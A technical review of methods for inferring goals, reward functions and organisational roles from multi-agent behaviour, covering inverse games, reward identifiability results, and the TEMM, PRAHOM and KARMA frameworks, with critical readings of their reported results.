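The risk is how much an action exposes two people to each other, I runs from 0 for a formal relationship to 1 for an intimate one, and γ sets how quickly intimacy reduces the discomfort. Suppose eating from the same burrito has a risk of 4, and γ = 1. The discomfort is 3.6 for two colleagues with I = 0.1 and 0.4 for a couple with I = 0.9. If fetching a knife to divide the burrito takes an effort of 2, the colleagues will fetch it and the couple won't, so sharing bites suggests a close relationship. If the only knife is far away and fetching it takes an effort of 5, both pairs will share bites, and the observer learns little about their relationship.

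In six preregistered experiments, 1,554 participants read short stories of this kind and judged how much a pair wanted something, how close the two were, or how much effort the alternatives would have taken. A language model listed the other things the pair could have done and scored them for the planner. The full model's predictions correlated with people's judgements at about 0.99 in each of the three studies. These correlations are between averages over many people and stories, so individual judgements would be harder to predict. The comparison with simpler models is more informative. A model without discomfort could not infer closeness at all, and a model with only discomfort missed the effect of the distant knife.

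The model treats each pair as a single planner with shared knowledge, so it can't represent a pair in which one person goes along reluctantly. In an artificial organisation, a penalty for acting outside one's role could take the place of discomfort, though Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

### Using oneself as the model

Both methods need someone to specify how agents plan. In *MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026), each agent instead learns this from its own experience. An agent has access to its own goal, which in MetaMind is a learned list of numbers, so it can train a network to recover that goal from its own actions. It then checks whether the recovered goal would lead it to take the same actions. Finally, it uses the network to infer other agents' goals from their actions.

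This works only if the others behave enough like the observer. The paper defines this condition precisely for a fixed list of possible goals. Let δ measure how far another agent's actions depart from what the observer would have done with the same goal. Let m be the smallest difference between the prediction errors for the true goal and those for any other goal on the list. The true goal leaves an error of at most δ, and every other goal leaves at least m − δ. If δ is less than half of m, the observer picks the true goal because it fits best. The theorem applies only if the true goal is on the list, and an observer usually can't measure δ without already knowing the goal.

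The researchers tested MetaMind mainly by how often its teams won StarCraft battles. On one map, where three units face five, it won 80.4% of the time, compared with 72.4% for MARIE, a method that pools the agents' information during training. They also replaced one member of each trained team with an agent from another training run and allowed some fine-tuning. The median win rate, averaged over eight maps, was 62.7% for MetaMind and 25.9% for MARIE. MetaMind evidently copes better with unfamiliar partners, but win rates don't measure whether it inferred their goals correctly. The goals it infers are also unlabelled lists of numbers, so an observer would still have to work out what they mean.

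### Learning from labelled missions

An observer with enough labelled examples doesn't need a planner. *MR-TGN* (Brammanayagam and Muniraj, 2026) trains a network to sort aircraft into teams and predict each team's mission. Real recordings with suitable labels weren't available, so the training data came from simulated air combat. The simulations had four scripted missions (two kinds of strike on a target, an attack on a ship, and reconnaissance), and a fifth class covered aircraft with no mission. In the attack missions, aircraft have different jobs, such as striker, flanker or decoy, so members of one team may fly quite differently.

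The network keeps a memory of each aircraft's past interactions. It also compares each aircraft's recent behaviour with eight "role prototypes", which it learns without labels. The table shows its accuracy in each phase of a mission alongside that of a similar network without prototypes.

| Phase | Teams | Missions | Missions, without prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: approach | 96.3% | 78.9% | 75.6% |
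| 2: aircraft separate into roles | 96.8% | 94.7% | 92.8% |
| 3: execution | 97.1% | 97.4% | 96.2% |

During the approach, aircraft on the same team fly together, which reveals the team but not its mission, since several missions begin similarly. The mission becomes clear once the aircraft split up, but by then teams are harder to identify unless the observer has watched from the start. When the record began in phase 2, accuracy in identifying teams in that phase fell from 96.8% to 93.5%.

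The prototypes add only one to three percentage points, and not in every case. With the shortened record, the network without them did slightly better in phase 3, at 94.0% against 93.1%. Removing the memory of past interactions had a much larger effect, lowering overall mission accuracy from 92.7% to 82.4%. Brammanayagam and Muniraj chose eight prototypes because that number gave early and stable predictions. They do not report comparing the prototypes with the simulator's own roles, so a prototype might correspond to a role such as "decoy" or to a style of turning that several roles share.

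Like any method with a fixed list of goals, the network also cannot recognise a mission that the researchers hadn't scripted, because it can only choose among its five classes.

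## Recovering reward functions, and why behaviour does not settle them

Goal inference usually starts from a list of possible goals, such as serving or helping to chop. A reward function is more flexible. It gives a number to every action in every state, so it can express trade-offs, such as how long a delay C would accept to avoid bumping into B. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal or nearly so. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of reward functions that fit a known policy and gives algorithms for choosing one, including an algorithm for observers who have only a limited number of trajectories.

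Observers often simplify the search by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

R(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + w₂f₂(s, a) + …

In the kitchen, the features might be dishes served, collisions and steps walked. The observer tries some weights, works out the best policy for them, compares it with C's behaviour and adjusts the weights.

### Inverse games

Because agents' best actions depend on one another, an observer of several agents has to assume something about how they have adapted. The usual assumption is that they are at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. Papers on driving usually write this in terms of costs, which are negative rewards:

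Jᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≤ Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*)

Here Jᵢ is agent i's total cost, πᵢ* is its equilibrium policy, and π₋ᵢ* are the policies of the other agents. The condition must hold for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ. An inverse game is the problem of finding objectives for which the observed trajectories are an equilibrium, or close to one.

Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, write the maximum-likelihood version as

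maximise p(y | x, u) over x, u and θ, where (x, u) is an equilibrium of the game Γ(θ)

The record is y, the true states and actions are x and u, and θ contains the unknown parts of the agents' objectives, such as which lane each driver wants. If the errors in the record are normally distributed with equal variance, the best θ is the one whose equilibrium has the smallest squared distance from the record. A program can search for it by guessing θ, solving the game and measuring the mismatch. It then calculates how a small change in θ would shift the equilibrium, adjusts θ to reduce the mismatch, and repeats.

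### A left turn at an intersection

Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, tested this approach in a driving simulation. A robot car meets another car that will either turn left across its path or go straight. At each time step, a car's cost is

(distance from its goal)² + 0.1 × (control effort)² + 400 × (shortfall from the safe distance)³

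The robot knows this formula but not the other car's goal. Until the other car begins its manoeuvre, both goals fit its movements about equally well, so maximum likelihood may select either. In one run it selected "straight", and the robot drove on and couldn't avoid a collision when the other car turned.

A Bayesian inverse game returns a probability distribution over objectives instead of a single estimate. Computing this distribution exactly is intractable, so the researchers trained an autoencoder with a game solver inside it. The network outputs a goal for the other car, the solver computes how both cars would drive given that goal, and training adjusts the network until the result resembles the recorded driving. The recordings don't need labels for the drivers' goals. After training on 560 simulated encounters, the network could draw 1,000 possible goals in about 7 milliseconds. While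 the evidence was ambiguous, these goals fell into two groups, and the robot planned for both.

The researchers ran 1,500 trials. The table gives collision rates for those in which the other car turned left.

| Method | Other car arrives first | Robot arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, planning for the whole distribution | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| Bayesian, using only the most probable goal | 0.78% | 2.24% |
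| Maximum likelihood | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Goal drawn from the prior, with no inference | 17.83% | 7.59% |

A "collision" here means that the cars came closer than they ever did when the robot knew the other car's goal, so some may have been near misses. Maximum likelihood did hardly better than no inference. The Bayesian method did well even when the robot used only the most probable goal, so most of the benefit seems to come from combining the evidence with a good prior. However, the test drivers' goals came from the same distribution as those in the training data, and the other car planned by solving the assumed game. Human drivers' goals may follow a different distribution, and human drivers may not plan this way.

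In another test, two cars drove along a single-lane road. When the rear car's desired speed was higher than the front car's speed, the rear car had to slow down, so its desired speed had no visible effect. The Bayesian method returned a broad distribution over desired speeds, close to the prior. This is correct, because watching the car for longer in the same position would reveal nothing more about its desired speed.

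The result also depends on what kind of equilibrium the observer assumes. Jain and colleagues' solver plans a whole sequence of actions for each car, and the cars replan as they drive. *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses policies that specify a response to each state. It also lets agents depart from the lowest-cost behaviour and stay closer to a reference policy, especially in risky situations. An observer could therefore attribute a cautious highway merge to a strong dislike of collisions under one model and to ordinary driving habits under the other.

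### When agents misjudge one another

An ordinary inverse game assumes that the agents know one another's objectives, even though the observer doesn't. Khan and colleagues simulated two drivers who wanted to end up in the same lane, each mistaken about where the other was heading. Large mistakes often led to deadlock. An observer who assumed that the drivers knew each other's goals might conclude that both wanted to stay in their current lanes.

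In a level-2 inverse game, the observer also infers what each agent thinks the others want. Each agent solves the game it believes it is playing, then carries out its own part of the solution. The observer looks for the combination of objectives and beliefs that best explains the agents' behaviour. If each objective has one unknown, the observer must estimate four unknowns instead of two for two agents, and 100 instead of ten for ten agents.

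In the lane-change example, the level-2 method first inferred that each driver thought the other was aiming for the middle of the road. This explained the deadlock, but it was wrong. When the second car began to change lanes, the method quickly corrected its estimate of what that driver believed about the first car. Its estimate of the first driver's belief moved towards the true value but did not reach it, because the cars had separated and the belief no longer affected how they drove.

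A level-2 model can always fit the data at least as well as an ordinary one, because it includes the case where all the agents agree about everyone's objectives. A better fit is therefore weak evidence that the agents misunderstood one another. Khan and colleagues also proved that the fitting problem is non-convex even in simple games, so a search may stop at an explanation that fits better than similar ones but is not the best overall.

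### Many rewards fit the same policy

If C's reward is zero whatever happens, every policy is optimal, including C's, so a reward of zero fits any log. Likewise, if every agent's reward is zero, every joint policy is a Nash equilibrium. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This avoids zero, but the rule chooses among rewards that all fit the behaviour, so the behaviour is not evidence for the chosen reward over the others.

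Other rewards look informative and still can't be told apart. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied potential-based shaping, which adds a bonus to each move from state s to state s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ is the potential, which can be any function of the state, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose Φ is 5 when C is at the chopping board and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.9. Going to the board earns a bonus of 4.5, and leaving it brings a penalty of 5. If C leaves one step after arriving, discounting reduces the penalty to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the visit brings no net gain. Over a whole episode, the discounted bonuses and penalties add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, if the potential is zero at the end. C can't change this total, so its optimal policies stay the same. An observer who recovered R′ might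 still conclude that C likes being at the chopping board.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward by a positive factor, only changes of this kind preserve the optimal policy in every environment.

### Opposite goals, same behaviour

These results assume that the agent plans well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered an observer who doesn't know how well the agent plans. They split an agent into a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

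Without further assumptions, every reward fits, because the planner might ignore the reward and always produce π. An agent could also have a perfectly sensible planner and reward, p and R, and be indistinguishable from one with the opposite of both. Define the opposite planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

C may want dishes to reach the tables and be good at getting them there, or it may want to keep dishes off the tables and plan so badly that it always does what a good server would do. C would behave the same way in every kitchen in either case.

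Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the second explanation, even though it seems absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and reward. Turning p and R into their opposites takes only a few extra instructions, so both explanations are about equally simple. Some useless explanations are nearly as simple as any that fit the behaviour. One pairs a planner that maximises immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for anything else. A short program can build this pair from the policy, and any other pair that fits must also produce the policy, so it can't be much simpler.

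Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable account of a person would be more complex than these useless explanations, because it would have to specify the person's many biases. They support this claim with informal arguments rather than a proof, and it may not hold for a trained agent that plans almost perfectly. For such an agent, the goal "serve every dish" combined with a standard planner could be a very short explanation, but the useless ones would be about as short, so simplicity could not decide between them.

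The conclusion depends on using a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the preferred explanation takes one character and all others are extremely long, but the preference would then come from the language.

### What several equilibria add

The feasible reward set contains every combination of rewards for which the observed policies are an equilibrium. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) illustrates how large this set can be with a stag hunt in which two players each choose stag or hare. The observer sees both choose stag. This shows only that neither player would gain by switching to hare while the other keeps hunting stag, so four of the eight payoffs can take any value.

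The table compares a stag hunt with two other games from the paper that also fit. The games are symmetric, so the table lists only one player's payoffs.

| | Stag hunt | Game X | Game Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| I hunt stag, the other hunts hare | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| I hunt hare, the other hunts stag | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both hunt hare | 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Equilibria without random choices | both stag, or both hare | both stag | both stag, or one of each |

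If one player switched to hare, the other should follow in the stag hunt but keep hunting stag in X and Y. An observer who has only ever seen two stag hunters can't predict whether the other player would switch. With a single agent, all optimal policies earn the same total reward, but in a game each player's total may differ between equilibria. Freihaut and Ramponi consider requiring a reward to fit every equilibrium of the original game, which would exclude X and Y. But the observer would have to know those equilibria, and finding even one is computationally intractable in general.

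### Assuming how rational the agents are

Noisy behaviour can reveal more than perfect behaviour, because mistakes show how much the agent loses by making them. Suppose both players in the stag hunt follow the Boltzmann rule used for goal inference, with β = 0.5 for one and β = 1 for the other. This leads to an equilibrium in which they hunt stag 78% and 89% of the time. Let x be the gain from choosing stag over hare when the other player hunts stag, and y the gain from choosing hare over stag when the other hunts hare. If the observer knows both values of β and that the game is symmetric, the frequencies give two equations:

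0.89x − 0.11y = ln(0.78/0.22) / 0.5 ≈ 2.53

0.78x − 0.22y = ln(0.89/0.11) / 1 ≈ 2.09

The solution is x ≈ 3 and y ≈ 1, which matches the stag hunt and rules out X and Y. Assuming noisy rationality with a positive β also rules out a reward of zero, which would make both players choose at random, and reversed planners, which would favour bad actions.

The four payoffs themselves remain unknown. If we add 10 to a player's payoff whenever its partner hunts stag, x and y stay the same, because the player gets the extra 10 whatever it does. The observer therefore can't tell whether a player is pleased or indifferent when its partner hunts stag.

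Larger games leave more of the rewards unknown, because rewards depend on combinations of actions while each policy covers only one agent's actions. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies noisy equilibria in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. If each player has ten actions, the game has 100 payoffs, but the two policies give only 18 equations. The observer can still find a unique answer if the payoffs are a weighted sum of at most 18 known features and enough of the equations are independent. Otherwise, the paper's algorithm estimates the whole set of weights that fit the policies.

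If the rationality parameter β is also unknown, the observer can't separate it from the scale of the rewards, so *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) fixes the overall size of the reward weights. The weights and β then have a unique solution if the equations are informative enough and the players don't choose all their actions equally often.

Another option is to assume that each player's action contributes separately to the reward. Freihaut and Ramponi show that in a game of pure conflict, this assumption determines the rewards up to a constant. But it would be a poor one for the kitchen, where the value of C's chopping depends on whether A is already chopping.

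Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative", because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and can't be learned from observation alone. They think people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want. If an assumption is wrong, for example because the agent's mistakes are systematic rather than random, more data may make the observer more confident in the wrong reward.

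### Watching the agents elsewhere

Data from different environments can expose a shaping bonus. With γ = 0.9, C gained nothing from a one-step visit to the chopping board. If C has the same reward but γ = 0.5, the visit still earns 4.5, while the discounted penalty for leaving is only 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. An agent that really had this bonus would therefore start making detours to the board. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a single noisily rational agent's behaviour under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity.

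Changing the kitchen's layout helps identify the reward if the reward depends only on the current state and action. The average bonus for an action then depends on where the action is likely to lead, which changes with the layout. But if the reward can also depend on where the action actually led, as in the shaping formula, the bonuses cancel in every layout. Changing the environment also cannot distinguish a planner and reward from their opposites, because the two pairs always produce the same behaviour.

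### Intervening

In the stag hunt, the observer could replace one player with an agent that always hunts hare. If the other player switches to hare, X and Y are ruled out. On the single-lane road, moving the front car out of the way would reveal the rear car's target speed. Interventions like these show how agents act in situations that their usual behaviour never produces, and well-chosen ones can distinguish between rival goals. However, a trained agent may respond badly to a partner simply because it never encountered one like it in training.

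In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) have the observer interact with the agent whose reward it is inferring. In one of their examples, a robot opens doors for a person in a maze and has to work out where the person is going. Their algorithm alternates between fitting the person's reward to the latest interactions and adjusting the robot's policy to earn more of its own reward. The robot therefore doesn't choose doors to learn the person's destination, and it may never open the one that would distinguish two destinations. The method also penalises large reward parameters, which helps select among rewards that fit the behaviour but doesn't make the selected one more likely to be true.

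### Relying on what the rewards agree about

An observer may not need a unique reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a way to check whether the remaining ambiguity matters for a given use. Someone who wants only an optimal policy for the same task can ignore potential-based shaping. Someone predicting two stag hunters can ignore the differences between the three games as long as both keep hunting stag, but not once one of them switches.

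This approach removes none of the ambiguity, so it works only when the feasible rewards agree on what the observer needs to know. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* notes that two theories with identical predictions are equally useful for making predictions. They may not be equally useful when they describe preferences that someone intends to act on. If C's designers only want to predict what C will do tomorrow, they can use either the ordinary explanation or the reversed one. If they give the inferred reward to a new agent that plans well, that agent will be a good server under the ordinary explanation but will keep dishes off the tables under the reversed one.

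## Reconstructing a whole organisation from trajectories

Even if an observer could recover each agent's reward exactly, the rewards would leave out much of what the kitchen's designers wrote down, such as which goals belong together in a mission and whether C is obliged to serve or only permitted to. TEMM (Trajectory-based Evaluation in MOISE+MARL) is an attempt to recover roles, missions, permissions and obligations together. Soulé and colleagues developed it as part of MOISE+MARL, a framework that connects the organisational model MOISE+ with multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL).

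The framework lets designers impose an organisation on agents during training, and analysts can use TEMM to infer one from the agents' behaviour afterwards. Analysts can therefore compare the inferred organisation with a known one, which Silva and Chernova couldn't do with their football roles.

### Imposing roles during training

The role action guide masks every action the agent's role doesn't allow. The mask has a hardness between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the framework applies it at each step, so at hardness 1 the agent can never break its role. If the server's hardness is 0.8 and an untrained C picks evenly among the actions open to it, the mask is absent on a fifth of the steps. C will chop or pass on half of those, so it breaks its role on 10% of all steps.

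The framework also changes the reward. A role reward guide subtracts a penalty when an agent acts outside its role, and a goal reward guide adds a bonus when the agent's history contains a pattern typical of a goal. Designers write these patterns in a notation similar to that used for text searches. For example, [dish ready, serve]⟨1,\*⟩ matches any history in which C sees a ready dish and serves it at least once.

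The size of the bonus depends on whether the role obliges or merely permits the agent to pursue the mission. The framework multiplies the bonus by

1 / (1 − p + ε)

where p is 1 for an obligation and 0 for a permission, and ε is a positive number. With ε = 0.01, the bonus counts 100 times for an obligatory mission and about once for a permitted one. An obligation is therefore a strong incentive that an agent can still fail to act on, whereas a ban at hardness 1 is absolute. C could wait for a whole episode and serve nothing without ever taking a forbidden action.

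Soulé and colleagues' explanation of hardness doesn't match their main formula. In the formula as printed, an agent can take any action when a random number falls below the hardness, so a hardness of 1 would never restrict the agent. The experiments fit the text's explanation, since agents at hardness 1 broke no rules. The penalty is also inconsistent, growing with hardness in the text but shrinking with it in the formula.

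### How TEMM infers an organisation

TEMM uses the joint trajectories from several test episodes after training. It first infers roles, defining a role as a policy whose trajectories all contain a "common longest sequence". It uses hierarchical clustering to group the trajectories and find these sequences. For C's two episodes in the kitchen, the sequence is "wait, wait, serve, serve" if we allow gaps and "wait, serve" if we don't. Soulé and colleagues describe TEMM informally and don't specify whether it allows gaps.

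Looking for a shared sequence can expose a bad merger. Single linkage grouped A's episode with both of C's, but no action occurs in all three, so their common sequence is empty. That would give an analyst a reason to reject the merger, which the distances alone did not do.

TEMM also infers which roles inherit from which. In MOISE+, attackers inherit from players, so we would expect the attackers' common sequence to contain the players' sequence. The paper's definition reverses this, placing the inheriting role's sequence inside that of the role it inherits from, which taken literally would make players inherit from attackers.

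TEMM infers goals from joint observations, each of which records what all the agents observe at one step. It draws a graph of how each team moves from one joint observation to the next, and merges these graphs into one. K-means then groups trajectories that pass through similar joint observations. From each group, TEMM samples joint observations reached by successful teams and treats them as goals. Soulé and colleagues suggest choosing a bottleneck, a small set of joint observations that the whole team passes through at some point. Otherwise, the analyst can sample evenly from trajectories that vary little.

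A bottleneck is not always a goal. Every successful episode in the kitchen may include a moment when a plated dish is on the counter and a dirty pan is on the stove. The team works towards the plated dish, but the dirty pan is only a side effect. With inverse planning, an observer could compare the team's actions with those of a team whose goal was a dirty pan. TEMM does not make this comparison, so the analyst has to use judgement to rule out the dirty pan as a goal.

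TEMM arranges the goals into plans using only sequences and choices, so it cannot express a parallel plan in which A chops for the next dish while B cooks the current one. It then defines a mission as the set of goals that one or more agents achieve.

The last step connects roles with missions. TEMM infers an obligation if agents in a role achieve the goals of one mission and no others during a given period, and a permission if they may achieve other goals too. From episode 2 alone, TEMM would infer that C has an obligation to serve. Adding episode 1, in which C also helps with the chopping, could change this to a permission. But the designers required C to serve every plated dish, and an agent can obey that rule while also doing other things, so TEMM's test is stricter than MOISE+'s definition of obligation. TEMM also treats a habit as evidence of an obligation, even if the agent serves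 only because it is near the hatch.

TEMM finally calculates organisational fit, which in this case measures how closely the agents' behaviour matches the inferred specification:

organisational fit = structural fit + functional fit

Structural fit is based on the gap between the agents' sequences and those of the inferred roles. Functional fit is based on the distance between the agents' joint observations and those that TEMM selected as goals. Both differences should be small when agents conform, but the score is high, and the paper doesn't explain the conversion. It also doesn't give the scale of the two parts. All the reported totals are below 1. A score of 0.87 is high if the researchers rescaled the sum to a maximum of 1, but it is less than half the maximum if each part can reach 1. They interpret it as high, which suggests that they rescaled the sum. Without separate scores for the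 two parts, a reader can't tell whether a team had clear roles, clear goals or some of each.

### Training with and without an organisation

Soulé and colleagues tested the framework in four simulated environments. In Predator-Prey, several predators have to catch prey. In Overcooked, a chef, an assistant and a server prepare dishes. The other two are a warehouse with transporters and inventory managers, and a computer network that agents defend against attacks.

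The researchers first trained teams without an organisation, using four algorithms, MADDPG, MAPPO, QMIX and COMA. For each environment, they took the algorithm that earned the most reward and used it to train a new team with an imposed specification at hardness 1. The table compares the two teams. "Forbidden actions" is the rate at which the unconstrained team broke the rules they later imposed on the second team. "Consistency" compares the imposed specification with the one TEMM inferred.

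| Environment | Algorithm | Fit, unconstrained | Fit, constrained | Consistency | Forbidden actions, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey | MADDPG | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 12.3% |
| Overcooked | MAPPO | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 7.1% |
| Warehouse | QMIX | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 7.8% |
| Network defence | COMA | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 12.2% |

Fit to the inferred specification rose in every environment. In Predator-Prey it rose from 0.43 to 0.87, slightly more than doubling. The paper calls this a 44% increase, but it is a rise of 44 percentage points. The 89% reported for Overcooked is a relative increase, so the two figures aren't comparable.

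The constrained teams took no forbidden actions because a mask at hardness 1 makes those actions impossible. This is useful for controlling the agents, but it isn't evidence that they learned their roles. One way to find out would be to remove the masks after training and see whether C still left the chopping alone. The researchers did compare hardness levels, and found more violations at lower ones. At hardness 0, the rates in Overcooked and the warehouse were 7.1% and 7.8%, the same as for the unconstrained teams. Either the penalty was inactive at hardness 0, as the text's version of the rule implies, or it made no difference.

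The constrained teams also earned 12% to 23% more reward. A mask only removes options, so it can't raise the highest reward a team could earn. If the totals leave out the framework's own bonuses, the imposed organisation must have helped training find good behaviour that the unconstrained teams missed. The choice of algorithm, if anything, favoured the unconstrained teams, because the researchers picked the one that did best without constraints.

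To see how much the goals contributed, they also trained teams with roles but no goals, based on the simpler Agent/Group/Role model. They report this comparison for three of the environments.

| Environment | Reward, no organisation | Reward, roles only | Reward, roles and goals | Fit, roles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey | 200.1 | 208.4 | 245.8 | 0.56 |
| Overcooked | 348.2 | 348.9 | 391.2 | 0.58 |
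| Warehouse | 257.4 | 278.6 | 307.1 | 0.61 |

In Overcooked, roles alone made almost no difference to the reward. Fit rose from 0.48 to 0.58 with roles alone and to 0.91 with both roles and goals, so roles alone produced only about a quarter of the total increase. Much of the rest may follow from how fit is scored. Goal bonuses reward agents for reaching particular situations, so successful teams will reach them more regularly, and TEMM will then include those situations in the goals it infers for the team. Reporting structural and functional fit separately would have shown whether goals also made the roles clearer.

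Soulé and colleagues conclude that the framework suits MADDPG and MAPPO better than QMIX, which chooses actions by estimating their value. They say QMIX's behaviour was more variable, but their figures don't support this. Under constraints, the standard deviation of QMIX's reward was 13.8, compared with 15.2 for MADDPG, and QMIX had the second-highest consistency of the four. The main results also include only one algorithm per environment, so any difference between algorithms could be due to the environments, such as a warehouse and a kitchen.

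### High fit for the wrong organisation

The unconstrained teams complied with the researchers' rules about nine times out of ten, yet their fit was at most 0.50. Both results can hold because TEMM doesn't measure fit against those rules. It infers an organisation from a team's behaviour and then measures how well the same team's behaviour matches that organisation, so the score reflects how regular the team's behaviour is.

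Suppose that in every episode A fetches, chops, cooks and serves while B and C wait. TEMM would find one role that does all the work and another that does nothing, and the agents would match these roles perfectly. The designers wanted three jobs, but the calculation would not lower the score for this mismatch. If C sensibly helped with chopping whenever A fell behind, its trajectories would vary more and fit might go down.

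Fit also depends on how many roles the analyst allows. To approximate structural fit, we can score each episode in the kitchen log by the share of its actions that belong to its role's common sequence, allowing gaps, and average the scores.

| Inferred roles | Average score |
|---|---|
| 2: B alone, A grouped with C | 0.25 |
| 3: A, B and C | 0.83 |
| 4: A, B, and a separate role for each of C's episodes | 1.00 |

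With three roles, each of C's episodes scores only 4/6, because two of its actions fall outside "wait, wait, serve, serve". A and B score 1 only because the log has one episode of each. Splitting C into two roles also gives a perfect score, as it did with the Davies-Bouldin index, because each role then has only one episode. The comparison between constrained and unconstrained teams would therefore be fair only if the analyst used similar clustering settings for both.

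Soulé and colleagues say that TEMM's users need to configure both kinds of clustering by hand to avoid inferring a false organisation, and they advise users to study the results and remove any remaining noise. An expert may well improve the results this way. But in these experiments, the people adjusting the settings had also written the intended specification, so they could have unintentionally favoured settings that reproduced it.

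The evidence that fit is a valid measure is also weak. The researchers expected constraints to make teams more organised, and fit rose when they applied them. They also watched agents in environments they could display, such as Predator-Prey, and judged that the agents followed their roles. But masks leave agents with fewer actions, which tends to make their trajectories more alike, so fit could rise under almost any constraint. Training a team with arbitrary roles, such as a server that may serve only on even-numbered steps, would show how much of the increase comes from regularity alone.

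Consistency is better evidence, because it involves the imposed specification, and a regular team with the wrong organisation should score badly on it. Scores of 0.76 to 0.89 suggest that TEMM recovers much of an organisation when one exists. However, the test was fairly easy, because if a mask allows C only to wait and serve, C's trajectories will contain nothing else, and even a simple count of actions would distinguish C from A. The paper gives no formula for consistency and describes it variously as agreement between behaviour and specification, between the inferred and imposed specifications, and between agents and their inferred roles. It also reports no consistency scores for the unconstrained teams, so we don't know what a team never given the specification would score.

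The specifications may also have made the test easier. Soulé and colleagues acknowledge a possible bias, since they designed them to cover every observation an agent could receive, while a real set of rules is likely to have gaps. If the kitchen's rules didn't cover a fire, C's behaviour in a fire would come from training alone, and TEMM might attribute it to C's role or treat it as noise.

A low fit score is easier to interpret than a high one. It means the inferred roles and goals summarise the team's behaviour poorly, so an analyst should hesitate to describe the agents in those terms. The researchers warn against assuming that every trained team resembles an organisation.

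### PRAHOM: starting from known roles

TEMM's forerunner relied more openly on the designer's knowledge. *A MARL-based Approach for Easing MAS Organization Engineering* (Soulé, Jamont and colleagues, 2025) presented a design process, AOMEA, and its inference method, PRAHOM. The designer first specifies which observations and actions are typical of a role. In the paper's example, an agent is a "follower" if its history contains the observation "order received" and either the action "apply order" or "do nothing". PRAHOM looks for such patterns, then uses clustering and counts of actions to generalise from them.

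This means the inferred roles have names from the start, unlike TEMM's clusters. But the accuracy of the names depends on the patterns used to assign them. For example, an agent that receives an order and ignores it would also count as a follower.

Soulé and colleagues tried PRAHOM on four environments and described the inferred organisations in words, without scoring them. In Pistonball, where a row of pistons moves a ball from right to left, most pistons behaved alike and so shared one role. In a game with knights and archers, the knights approached the zombies and the archers backed away. In a version of Predator-Prey with communication, PRAHOM found that a leader had authority over the other predators. These results are sensible. However, knights and archers are different kinds of unit, and the leader was part of the game's design, so an observer could have listed the roles in both games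 without seeing any of the agents' behaviour.

The fourth environment, in which agents defend a swarm of drones against malicious software, had no such built-in roles, and no clear ones emerged. PRAHOM did detect that agents often suspected neighbours that sent messages, and that agents within radio range of a suspected drone tended to switch off their communications for a while. The researchers used these patterns to write a team of agents by hand, which scored about −2,000, close to the top five results for that challenge.

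Building a new team from an inferred organisation is a more demanding test than measuring fit, because a description that omits something important should produce a worse team. The test would have been more informative if it had included a second hand-written team whose designers hadn't seen the hints. The researchers said PRAHOM's results could be incomplete or noisy and proposed making more use of supervised and unsupervised learning, as TEMM later did with clustering.

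### KARMA: imposing the inferred roles

*Streamlining Resilient Kubernetes Autoscaling with Multi-Agent Systems* (Soulé, Jamont and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to Kubernetes, software that runs many small programs on a cluster of computers and can add or remove copies as demand changes. Their system, KARMA, trains agents in a simulation of the cluster, then lets them adjust the number of copies in the real one. The agents have four roles, which cover bottlenecks, floods of hostile traffic, crashed programs and shortages of computing power.

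KARMA defines hardness more clearly and limits it to 0 or 1. When hardness is 1, an agent can take only the actions its role allows. When it is 0, the agent can take any action, but the framework adjusts its reward according to whether it complied with its role. This supports the version of the penalty in the earlier paper's formula.

The inference still depends on people, and Soulé and colleagues call it a "manual post-training method". The method compares action sequences by dynamic time warping instead of looking for a common sequence, and groups them with hierarchical clustering. Analysts adjust the number of clusters to reduce noise, then name any cluster that doesn't match an existing role.

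Goals are states that successful teams visit with more than a certain probability:

goals = {s : P(s) > ε}

This ε is a threshold, unrelated to the ε in the bonus formula. If every episode begins in the same state, that state has a probability of 1 and passes any threshold below 1, even though it isn't a goal. Raising the threshold removes rare states first and keeps the starting state, so an analyst has to remove the starting state by hand.

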